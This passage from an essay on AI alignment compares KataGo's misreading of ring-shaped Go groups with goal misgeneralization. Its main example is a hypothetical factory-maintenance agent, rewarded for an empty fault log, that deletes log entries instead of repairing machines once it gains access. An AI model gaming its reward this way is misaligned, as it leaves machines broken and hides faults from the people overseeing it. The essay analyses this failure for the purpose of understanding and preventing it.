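These failures don't all have the same kind of cause. A system may misjudge how to achieve its aim, or it may have an aim that its designers didn't intend. KataGo misjudged how to win. Its search favours moves that its network rates as likely to win, and in the games on *Adversarial policies in Go* the network still gave it a high chance of winning while the ring was in danger. If KataGo had stopped playing to win, it would have chosen moves that it rated as losing.

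The Go results show how training can fail to distinguish between two rules that agree in almost every training situation. This is indirectly relevant to whether self-play gives AI systems unwanted motives, but it is not evidence that self-play does so.

A Go network can learn to count each of a group's liberties once, or it can learn a shortcut that fails on ring-shaped groups. Wu argues in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that the difference matters in so few positions in ordinary games that a network can end up adopting whichever rule is slightly easier to learn.

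The same thing could happen with aims. Suppose a company trains an AI agent in simulation to maintain the machines in a factory. The agent earns 1 point for each day that ends with an empty fault log. Training could produce an agent that aims for working machines or one that aims for an empty log.

| Situation | Agent that aims for working machines | Agent that aims for an empty log |
|---|---|---|
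| Training: only repairs clear the log | Repairs the machines and earns 1 | Repairs the machines and earns 1 |
| In use: the agent can also delete entries | Repairs the machines and earns 1 | Deletes the entries and earns 1 |

During training, the two agents act identically and earn the same reward every day, so a billion more simulated days would not favor one over the other. The agent's final aim would depend on other things, such as what it learned earlier and which aim is easier for the network to represent.

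Adding days on which the agent can delete entries would not be enough, because both agents would still earn 1. Deleting entries is also quicker than repairing machines, so training might even favour the wrong aim. The designers would also have to change the reward, for example by checking the machines rather than the entries. In Go, the rules determine the score from the final position, and a program can change the score only by playing.

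The situation that separates the two aims may also appear only when the system becomes more capable. A weak agent might never find a way into the log's software, so its own experience would contain no examples of what it would do with that access. A stronger agent might find a way in on its first day in a real factory.

More capability would probably help with mistakes of judgement, at least partly, because those mistakes interfere with the system's own aim. When KataGo loses a ring-shaped group in training, it loses the game, which puts some pressure on it to improve. An agent that aims for an empty log is under no such pressure, and greater skill would make it better at keeping the log empty.

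Silver and Sutton's proposal to adjust the reward in response to users' reports would help in the factory, where someone would soon notice a stopped machine and complain. It is much less dependable when users can't tell that anything is wrong or find out only after the damage is done.
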